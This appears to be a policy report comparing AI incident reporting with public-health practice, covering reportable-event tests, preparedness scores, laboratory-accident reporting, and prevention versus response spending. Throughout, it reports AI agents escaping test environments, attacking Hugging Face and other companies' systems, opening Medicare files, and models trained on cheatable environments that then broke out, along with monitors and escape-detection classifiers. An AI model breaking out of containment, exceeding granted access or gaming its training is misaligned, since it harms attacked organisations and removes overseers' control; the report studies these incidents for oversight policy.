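| An agent opens Australia's Medicare files | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies model weights but has hurt nobody yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody can switch off the copy | Yes |
| Anthropic's biological filters are off for contractors | Arguable | Yes | No | No | Borderline |
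| An agent repeats a known trick but stays inside its test environment | No | No | No | No | No |

For the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, three answers are clearly yes. OpenAI had not expected its agents to escape, they also used accounts on other outside services, and Hugging Face had to cancel stolen credentials. OpenAI would have had to report the attack even if the company had argued that an attack without injuries wasn't serious. Cal OES found that the attack fell below California's threshold.

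OpenAI could also have met the deadline. It identified the attack on its own systems on 19 July, so it would have had until 21 July to assess the event and 22 July to notify officials. It told the public on 21 July. The test might have made more difference in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity by its agents. That activity was probably unexpected, so whether OpenAI had to notify officials would have depended on whether the agents could reach outside systems, which it would have had two days to determine.

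The test is weak when a developer can't tell within 48 hours whether an event is serious. In the case of its missing filters, Anthropic had to review the flagged conversations, which might have taken longer than that. It found no harm, which suggests that the event was not serious. A developer in that position should call officials to say that the review is under way, and decide on a formal report when it ends.

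A developer that wants to avoid reporting can also answer no too readily to the questions used to decide whether an event is reportable. Countries have the same temptation. WHO can't fine them, but it can follow up press accounts and other unofficial sources and ask a country to verify them. AI regulators could go further by requiring developers to keep their answers for every event they decided not to report, and by reading a sample each year. This would make it easy to spot a company that kept writing "not unexpected" about new kinds of escape.

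### How experts score a country's preparedness

Governments need to know before an outbreak whether a country could handle one. Three scoring systems are meant to measure this, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| System | Who gives the score | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| State self-assessment | A government rates its own capacities every year and reports to WHO | A developer's own risk report |
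| Joint External Evaluation | Visiting experts rate the country together with its officials, if the government invites them | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Global Health Security Index | Outside researchers rate nearly every country, mainly from published information | SaferAI's scores for developers' frameworks |

Self-assessment has the widest coverage. According to WHO's *International health regulations*, 100 per cent of countries have reported on the indicators at least once in nine years. That figure is weak evidence of whether they report regularly or honestly.

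It is harder for a government to overstate its preparedness in an external evaluation than in a self-assessment, because experts can ask to see the laboratory it claims to have. But external evaluations are voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce the Global Health Security Index, and they can assess a country without its invitation. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index covers 195 countries and uses 140 questions in six categories. These include how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak, its health system, and its political and economic risks. In the first edition, from October 2019, the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

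### Did the scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

COVID-19 tested the index within months. If preparation saves lives, countries with higher scores should have had lower death rates. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study of deaths up to July 2020, instead found weak positive correlations between scores and death rates, of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations.

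The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, so the assessors agreed closely about which countries were prepared. But neither set predicted which countries would have fewer deaths. Agreement between assessors is not evidence that they are measuring the right thing. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most published tests of the index had similarly poor results.

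Later research found that the relationship between the index and deaths changed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) looked at the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per person was 0.52, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, in the expected direction. Studies that stopped in mid-2020 had covered only the beginning of the pandemic.

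The answer also depended on how researchers counted deaths. Countries with weak health systems missed many COVID-19 deaths, so their official death counts were too low. Richer countries tend to score higher and to have older populations, and the virus was far more dangerous to older people. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and took national income into account. The table gives the results 300 days after each country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

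| Deaths used | Death-rate ratio for each extra 10% on the index | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

With both corrections, each extra 10 per cent on the index was associated with a death rate about 10.3 per cent lower (interval 0 to 19.5 per cent). The association was stronger at 100 days, when the death rate was 16 per cent lower (5 to 25 per cent).

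There were good reasons for these two corrections whatever the result. Governments had failed to record some deaths, and doctors knew early in 2020 that age greatly affected the risk of dying. The corrections are therefore less open to the objection that researchers who keep adjusting their data will eventually find the result they hoped for. A better objection is that well-prepared countries differ from others in many ways, such as how far people trust their government, and a comparison between countries can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of preparedness. The index probably measures something useful, but it is too rough to predict how one particular country will fare.

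### What this means for scoring developers

Nobody has yet shown that SaferAI's scores predict which developers will have fewer or less serious incidents. The scores can still help identify vague promises, but officials shouldn't treat a developer that scores 34 per cent as safer than one that scores 18 per cent until someone has tested the scores against actual incidents.

Such a test would be difficult because only twelve companies have been scored. With so few, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A correlation of 0.31, like the one in the early COVID-19 study, would reach that level only with about 41 companies, which is more than the number of frontier developers. Catastrophes are also so rare that most companies would probably have none to count.

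Researchers could get more data from small failures, such as safeguards that stopped running or agents that left their test environments. But this data would have the same problem as the early COVID-19 studies, because a company that monitors its models carefully will find and report more failures than one that doesn't look. This makes the 80 losses of control in California's complaint hard to interpret. Nobody can say whether OpenAI is unusually careless or just notices more of its failures without knowing how many similar events other developers missed.

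A developer can make a correction possible by reporting the share of planted violations that its monitors catch and the total number of runs. The two developers below are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 80 | 20 |
| Share of planted violations caught | 94% | 20% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 85 | 100 |
| Agent runs | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Estimated incidents per 100,000 runs | 14 | 50 |

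A looks four times as bad as B on the raw count, but after the correction B's rate is about three and a half times A's. The estimate assumes that monitors catch real violations as often as planted ones. They may catch a smaller share of the real ones, because staff tend to plant the kinds of violation they already know about. Comparisons should also separate hacking tests from ordinary office work, much as epidemiologists adjust for age, because one developer's models may be doing riskier work.

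Anyone running such a study should choose the outcome, the corrections and the end date before looking at the results. In the studies of the Global Health Security Index, the index looked useless or moderately good depending on those choices.

### Timing the response to real events

Another way to judge preparedness is to time how people respond to an outbreak. In 2021, public health specialists proposed a target called 7-1-7, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the early steps of its response within another seven days. Those steps include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public.

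A country can't meet the target just by producing documents, which is an advantage over a score based on them. Each missed interval also points to a particular weakness. Slow detection suggests that clinics need better tests or training, while slow notification suggests that staff don't know whom to call or are afraid to report.

By this standard, OpenAI narrowly missed the first two targets in the Hugging Face attack. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI identified it on its own systems eight days later, on 19 July, and told the public two days after that, on 21 July. OpenAI did much worse with the Medicare files, taking at least 44 days to detect the event and at least 10 more days to tell the Australian government.

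Developers shouldn't copy the target's numbers. A new virus usually needs weeks to infect thousands of people, whereas a thief can copy a stolen model in hours, and by every account the attack on Hugging Face was over within a week. A developer that met the seven-day detection target could still discover an attack only after it had ended. For agents with internet access, a one-day detection target would be more useful, and companies that monitor their agents continuously should be able to meet it.

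The three intervals themselves carry over to AI incidents. A developer could publish them for every incident in a periodic report, along with the median and the worst case. Officials could see whether the company was getting faster, even if there were too few incidents to test its framework statistically.

### Reporting laboratory accidents

In the United States, anyone who wants to keep or study certain dangerous organisms and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, must register with the government. The Federal Select Agent Program, which two federal departments run jointly, had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year.

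A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release means the material exposed a worker or got past the main containment barriers, so a needle injury, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet can all count. The laboratory has seven calendar days from discovery to send the complete form, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Staff can save the first notification and add details as they learn more.

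These are the latest yearly figures, for 2024:

| Type of report | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 | |
| Loss | 9 | Eight were record-keeping problems; the laboratory recovered the material in the other case |
| Release | 273 | 231 exposed workers; nobody fell ill |

After 224 of the releases, employers offered a total of 945 people health services such as check-ups, monitoring or antibiotics. Early reports help because treatment can begin before anyone has symptoms.

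If the programme had required reports only when a release caused a death or injury, as California does for stolen weights or loss of control, it would have received no reports of releases that year, and officials would not have known about 273 failures. The programme's experience also partly answers the worry that wide definitions will swamp an authority. It received 282 reports of losses and releases in 2024, between five and six a week, even though its definition of a release covers small spills and scratches.

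Wide reporting still takes up investigators' time with false alarms. All nine losses were referred to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and most turned out to be inventory errors. An AI authority should expect many of the alarming first reports it receives to have similarly mundane explanations.

The duty to report releases covers unregistered organisations as well as registered ones. Unregistered organisations, such as hospital laboratories that handled a patient's sample before they knew what was in it, were the source of 190 of the 273 releases. Those releases accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received health services. California's duty covers only frontier developers, so a hospital, testing company or small business that runs someone else's model has no matching obligation. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, the state could miss most of them.

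*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studies the programme for lessons about AI and concludes that it has probably reduced risk. By 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten organisations, when roughly 300 were registered. The paper also credits it with covering research from the start, before anyone uses a product, and with employing its own expert inspectors. The evidence includes interviews with three former officials of the agency that helps run the programme, who might be biased in its favour. The suspensions also show that laboratories broke the rules, but they don't prove that the programme prevented an outbreak. Even so, an inspector can stop dangerous work, and none of the three states' frontier AI laws gives officials that power.

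### Accidents that never reach the government

Few other countries have a national count of laboratory accidents like the American one. Chatham House, a research institute in London, found that many laboratories keep their own accident records and never pass the information to national officials. Even well-resourced countries often lack sufficient information. Some managers create a culture of fear in which workers hide mistakes to avoid reprisals. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since no country wants to be listed as a place where laboratory leaks cause outbreaks.

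Chatham House recommends that reports explain the root cause of an accident, including any part that senior managers played, and that officials learn about near misses too. For example, if an AI developer's filter was missing because an engineer entered the wrong setting, and the engineer's manager had cut the time for checks or ignored a warning, the report should include the manager's decisions as well as the engineer's mistake.

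The worst concealment was in the Soviet Union, where anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) in April 1979. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the toll as 68 deaths within six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government kept to that story for more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

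A false explanation like this can lead to deaths as well as hide guilt. Advice to avoid suspect meat doesn't help people who have breathed in spores, and antibiotics work best if patients take them early.

Meselson's team could work out the truth because the government didn't control the evidence from the wind, the dead and their families. Outsiders investigating an AI accident may have no such evidence, because the logs are usually on the developer's own servers. Hugging Face had records of the attack on its systems, but a failure that stayed inside OpenAI would have left no records outside the company. A law on incident reports therefore needs to require developers to preserve logs and let officials or independent investigators read them. OpenAI's limits on METR and Redwood's analysis would have mattered much less if a public investigator had been free to examine the rest.

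### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers report on their own products, so an honest report may lead to lawsuits and lost customers, whereas governments usually report diseases they did not create. Laboratory accidents are therefore a closer comparison than natural outbreaks, and Sverdlovsk is a warning of what can happen when the organisation that caused the harm also controls the explanation. But a state can fine a company or take it to court, while WHO depends heavily on countries' cooperation, so an AI authority has less reason to rely on trust and should use its powers.

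Health officials can also list the things they fear, and smallpox will stay on every list. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could be out of date within months, because a model can gain a new one between versions. Lists have limits even in biology. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the American programme because it covers known pathogens and can miss engineered ones, which may be more dangerous. They prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also makes laboratories assess the risks of research on new organisms.

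Ortega, of Apollo Research, proposes a way to define reportable events without a list. Before releasing a model, a developer would write its argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Anthropic would have had to report its missing filters under this rule if it had claimed that they covered all its traffic. The definition would also keep up with new capabilities as developers revised their arguments. But a company that made only vague claims would have little to report. The proposal also concentrates on models that the public can already use, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

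The best design for AI reporting is probably the one in the International Health Regulations, which combines a short list with four general questions. The list should name events rather than capabilities, because "someone copied the weights without permission" will mean the same thing in five years, however capable the model is. The questions can cover events that nobody thought to list.

These are the practices worth keeping, with the changes that AI requires:

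| Health practice | Use for AI | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions and a short list | Yes | List events; let officials inspect decisions not to report |
| Preparedness scores | With caution | Test them against incidents, corrected for how well each company monitors |
| 7-1-7 | Yes, for the three intervals | Much shorter targets |
| Immediate notice of laboratory releases, even without injury | Yes | Extend the duty to organisations that run other companies' models |
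| Relying on the reporter's own account | No | Preserve logs and give investigators access |

### Protecting those who report

Countries and companies have good reason to fear being punished for candour. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that saw this might well delay its next report.

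The regulations are meant to limit such reactions. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026), countries may not restrict travel and trade if a less restrictive, reasonable measure would protect health equally well. A country whose extra measures significantly interfere with travel or trade must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons. The Omicron restrictions suggest that this protection is too weak, because frightened governments imposed them and only argued about them afterwards.

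An AI law could give developers who report risks more protection than WHO can give countries that report outbreaks. The official who receives a developer's report often works for the state that would penalise the developer, so that state can bind itself in advance with a safe harbour like the one Kolt and colleagues proposed. WHO can't stop other countries from closing their borders to a country that reports an outbreak.

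Those who report a risk may also want something in return, and disagreement about this has held up the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Countries adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left its most contentious part for an annex that would set out how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and who gets the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists to get the data quickly and easily. Many poorer countries waited for COVID-19 vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed, so they want firm guarantees before they share.

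The annex was still unfinished in late 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September negotiators were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to have a list. After another round in November, countries repeated their commitment to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't start considering ratification until they adopt the annex, according to *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (Hindustan Times). The agreement is therefore not in force, despite the word "signed" in KBIA's headline.

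Outbreak reports have continued in the meantime because the older regulations require them. Lawmakers should likewise put AI developers' duty to report attacks into effect without waiting for an agreement on which technical secrets companies will share or what they will get in return.

Developers could still receive useful warnings in return for reporting. An authority could remove the company's name from an incident report and warn every other developer within days. If OpenAI had reported its irregular activity in May, and officials had recognised its importance, Anthropic and Meta might have checked their own test environments two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

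## How reports divide effort between prevention and response

Prevention lowers the chance of a harmful event, for example by training a model to refuse requests for malicious software. Response limits the damage once an event has begun, for example by stopping a runaway agent, warning the companies it attacked and restoring their systems. Developers have a limited number of engineers and governments have limited budgets, so putting more effort into one usually leaves less for the other. Reports influence that choice even when that isn't their purpose.

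### From a definition to a budget

The definitions in a report influence what developers test for, and the test results influence where they put staff and safeguards. Published findings also influence what governments act on.

In OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The definitions of these levels therefore affect how early OpenAI has to spend money on safeguards, and whether it has to spend it on its own research systems as well as its public service.

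Engineers also tend to fix the problems that somebody is looking for. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The three breaches it disclosed in July all happened in an outside company's test environment.

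Incidents can lead developers to change their tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. If a future model breaks the rules in that exercise, engineers will have a reason to work on the problem before release.

Definitions affect governments too. Cal OES read California's definition of a critical safety incident as excluding the Hugging Face attack, so nobody was required to send an official report to the office that would plan the state's response to the next one.

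### Did the Astra finding cause the restrictions?

An action that follows a report may have had another cause. The report is more likely to have caused the action if the developer had promised it in advance, or if the action fits the report better than it fits other recent events.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The rule predates the decision, since METR had quoted it in December 2025.

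The difficulty is that OpenAI had learned only 18 days before the announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. They can be partly separated by looking at when each measure began and which models it covered:

| Measure | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
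| Pause on running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet | The attack | It began immediately after the attack, before the Astra finding |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both | OpenAI cites both |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the attack | It covers models below the Critical level, and Sol took part in the attack |
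| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including outside training and tests | The finding | OpenAI added it for Astra after the finding on 7 August |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities | The finding | The framework requires safeguards at this level, and Astra took no part in the attack |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the pause would have lasted if only one of the two events had happened. The reasons also come from OpenAI, which benefits if people believe its framework works. Still, the extra monitoring for Astra is good evidence that a finding can change what a company does, because an attack by other models would not explain why only Astra needed it.

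These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A developer that expects a finding to lead to such costs has a reason to set its threshold too high or test less thoroughly, which is another argument for letting outsiders check the tests.

### What the breaches changed

The dates are even more misleading at Anthropic. Two of the many changes described in its post of 31 August can't be results of the July breaches, because Anthropic made them in the spring and disclosed the breaches in late July. It moved the 150 engineers in April. That spring it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was creating them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways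 to cheat.

Anthropic made other changes in response to the breaches. It paused outside companies' cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records in July, and that the search uncovered the three breaches. This is some of the best evidence that published incident reports change priorities, since Anthropic already had the records but had not noticed the breaches.

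Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives much better evidence of cause than a timeline can. It deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, so the training probably caused the difference. This result supports putting effort into repairing training environments, which is a form of prevention. It doesn't prove that flawed environments caused the July breaches, which Anthropic still treats as a hypothesis and only a partial explanation.

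### California's executive order

Governor Newsom responded to the breaches on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It asked state agencies to advise by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent evaluators inside large developers;
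- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down at once;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases.

The order's wording supports a causal link, but most of these ideas predate the breaches. CalMatters noted that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Only the wider definition is clearly based on the events of 2026. The breaches probably made Newsom more willing to accept ideas he had rejected.

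Newsom was under other pressure too. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders called for slower development. CalMatters also describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028. We can't say how much each of these contributed.

The reports that influenced the order appear to have been public and mostly voluntary. If OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed only what SB 53 required, Newsom might have had much less to respond to.

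The recommendations, published on 18 November, cover both prevention and response. According to Random Lengths News, they would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and hold the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The wider incident reports and the emergency shutdown power would help with response, though a shutdown order can't stop someone from running stolen weights.

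### Why reports lean towards prevention

SB 53 lists ten matters that a framework must cover, and only one, "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (in AGORA's copy), is mainly about response. This count is crude, because a developer could also discuss response when it explains how it manages internal use. But the wording adds to the imbalance, because weight theft that has not yet hurt anyone isn't a critical safety incident, so the act does not clearly require a plan for responding to it.

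Developers' own frameworks had a similar emphasis before the act took effect. METR identified nine elements common to these frameworks, and incident response is not among them. Two of the elements concern halting development or deployment, but they apply when safeguards are not ready, before any harm has happened. Individual frameworks may still include response plans.

Developers have understandable reasons for focusing on prevention. A developer controls its model but not the computers of a hospital that someone attacks with it. It can test a refusal filter before release and publish a score, but it can test a response plan only in a rehearsal or a real emergency. Writing about response also means admitting that the safeguards might fail.

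The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments have a political reason to favour restrictions on developers. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, but preparing society for attacks takes legislation, funding, and cooperation between agencies and the many organisations that might be attacked. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which people find morally satisfying.

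Some developers also prepare to respond. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted for days, should then stop within about an hour of detection, but the rules don't help if the monitoring misses the attack.

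### The case for prevention

Some harm can't be undone. A developer can't recall leaked weights, and a hospital can't revive patients who died while its systems were down. If a virus spreads easily, responders may save many people but won't save everyone.

Prevention is also efficient when one organisation controls the danger. A filter on a developer's servers protects every hospital from anyone who uses that service. To get the same protection through response, thousands of hospitals would each have to make backups, train staff and test their emergency plans, and those with the least money would probably finish last.

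Finally, an attack may damage the means of responding to it. If criminals shut down a region's hospitals and emergency phone lines, the people organising the response may be unable to reach one another. Plans made for a single hospital might not work at all.

But relying on one control is dangerous if that control fails, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan call the approach brittle. Anthropic's missing biological filters show that a control can be absent for months without anyone noticing. A developer's own controls also offer no protection against a similar model that someone else has published.

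### Why restriction buys limited time

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That average may not apply to a particular danger, because the index combines many tests and a model can catch up in mathematics before it does in hacking. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag could be closer to eight months.

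If an open-weight model matched Astra four months after Astra's release in early September 2026, defenders would have until early January 2027 to prepare. If it took eight months, they would have until early May. Limiting access to Astra would therefore delay the spread of its capabilities by only months, and defenders would need to use that time to prepare.

Response also has an advantage in that one measure can help with several threats. Offline backups help a hospital recover from an attack by an AI agent or by ordinary criminals. Disease monitoring can detect a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Both measures can work even when officials don't know which AI model, if any, was involved.

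Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet as a precedent. Worms, malicious programs that spread through networks, caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing fixes more reliably and paying people to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws became a standard part of defence, even though they were also freely available to attackers. During the painful transition, 15-year-olds were able to bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The precedent is more encouraging for software than for biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed with a security update.

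In this debate, "resilience" includes some prevention as well as response. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, include checks on orders for synthetic biological material, which lower the chance of an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which models people build and share becomes harder as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. A report should therefore distinguish between measures the developer can take and measures others must take, as well as between prevention and response.

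### Using the time to adapt

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* how restriction and adaptation can work together. Although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

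Misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Trying to keep that ability from criminals permanently would be both intrusive and ineffective, because a government would have to watch more and more people as the necessary computers became smaller and cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

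Toner proposes using the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, they can train the operators of power grids, build the newest models into security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they can stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

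A buffer gets longer if the dangerous ability spreads later or if defenders learn about it sooner. Risk reports can help defenders learn sooner. Toner treats a system card for OpenAI's Deep Research tool as one such warning, because OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In her view, the time to prepare had already begun.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals need better defences and a country can improve 100 a month. If work starts when a dangerous model is released and an open-weight model catches up four months later, 400 hospitals will be ready. If the developer warns the hospitals two months before release, 600 will be. An extra month of warning protects as many hospitals as an extra month of restriction. But if the hospitals wait three months for funding, only 100 will be ready when the open-weight model catches up, or 300 with the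 early warning.

There are several good objections to relying on adaptation:

- The time may be too short. Toner accepts that several new threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.
- Governments may waste it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience but think that the United States is bad at the kind of coordinated work it needs.
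- Biology can take longer than software. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, much longer than a four-month lag.
- Hospitals and taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a risk that developers create. A fee on large developers could pay for some of the work.

Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is less confident that adaptation would protect people from a highly capable AI system that escaped human control.

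Her argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where organisations can make useful improvements within months. For biological weapons, defences take longer to build and mistakes may kill far more people, so the case for restricting access for as long as possible is stronger. But a government that used the delay only to write more restrictions would have few defences when the capability spread.

### A worked example

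Invented figures can help show how prevention and response affect each other. Suppose a model creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Prevention halves the chance and costs $200 million a year. Response reduces the loss by 30 per cent and costs $100 million a year.

| Choice | Expected loss, $ million a year | Saved | Cost | Net gain |
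|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevention only | 500 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Response only | 700 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 350 | 650 | 300 | 350 |

Combining prevention and response gives the highest net gain, but together they save less than the sum of what each saves alone. Response saves $300 million by itself but only $150 million once prevention is in place, because prevention halves the number of disasters. After subtracting its cost, response still adds $50 million to the net gain. Prevention likewise saves $350 million instead of $500 million if response is already in place.

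A developer that exaggerates how well its safeguards work can therefore discourage spending on response. Suppose it reports that its safeguards cut the chance of disaster by 80 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Response would then appear to save only $60 million a year and cost $100 million, so a government would reasonably reject it. The government would thereby miss a net gain of $50 million a year.

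The result changes if response also helps with other threats. Suppose ordinary cyberattacks cause another $1 billion in expected losses each year, and the same response measures cut those losses by 30 per cent. The developer's safeguards don't affect these attacks. Response then saves $450 million even with prevention in place, for a net gain of $350 million. A government that evaluated response only as a defence against AI would miss two thirds of these savings.

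The chance of disaster is also very uncertain. If it were 0.3 per cent a year, prevention would save $150 million and response by itself $90 million, so neither would save enough on this threat alone to cover its cost. Response would still be worth buying if it also reduced ordinary cyberattacks. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to favour measures that help with several threats.

The calculation assumes that response works equally well against every disaster. If safeguards stop amateurs, the attacks that get through may come from skilled groups and be harder to contain. The calculation also averages losses, so $100 billion lost once in a century counts the same as $1 billion lost every year, although a country can absorb the smaller losses much more easily. Counting deaths would add further reasons to avoid the worst outcomes. A government might therefore sensibly spend more than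 the table suggests.

### The economics of pandemic prevention

Pandemic funding, by contrast, favors response over prevention. According to the 2023 paper *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and the negotiations for the pandemic agreement appeared to focus mainly on detecting and responding to human illness, and gave less priority to stopping spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to people.

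In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (2022), Bernstein and colleagues estimated that better monitoring of spillover, better management of the wildlife trade and less deforestation would together cost about $20 billion a year. That was less than a twentieth of their lowest estimate of the value of lives lost each year to new viruses from animals.

According to *Infection threat shapes our social instincts*, Dobson and colleagues had earlier estimated that prevention would cost up to $31 billion a year, while COVID-19 was expected to cost $11.5 trillion in lost productivity. They calculated that prevention would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another pandemic in the next year by about a quarter, which implies a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year. If the chance were only 0.5 per cent, prevention would have to cut it by about half to pay for itself.

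*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated the cost of prevention at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year and the cost of managing pandemics at $30.1 billion. The review calls this a three-to-one advantage for prevention, but we can't tell which is the better investment without estimating how many pandemics prevention would stop. Countries that paid for prevention would still need some capacity to respond.

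The benefits of prevention also depend heavily on rare disasters. According to a World Bank analysis cited in *Infectious disease and economics*, six major outbreaks between 1997 and 2009 cost at least $80 billion, or $6.7 billion a year. If those had been the only outbreaks, spending $10.3 billion a year to prevent them would have cost more than it saved. Prevention looks well worth the money only when the calculation includes a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The same is probably true of AI, so an estimate based only on the incidents of 2026 would undervalue prevention.

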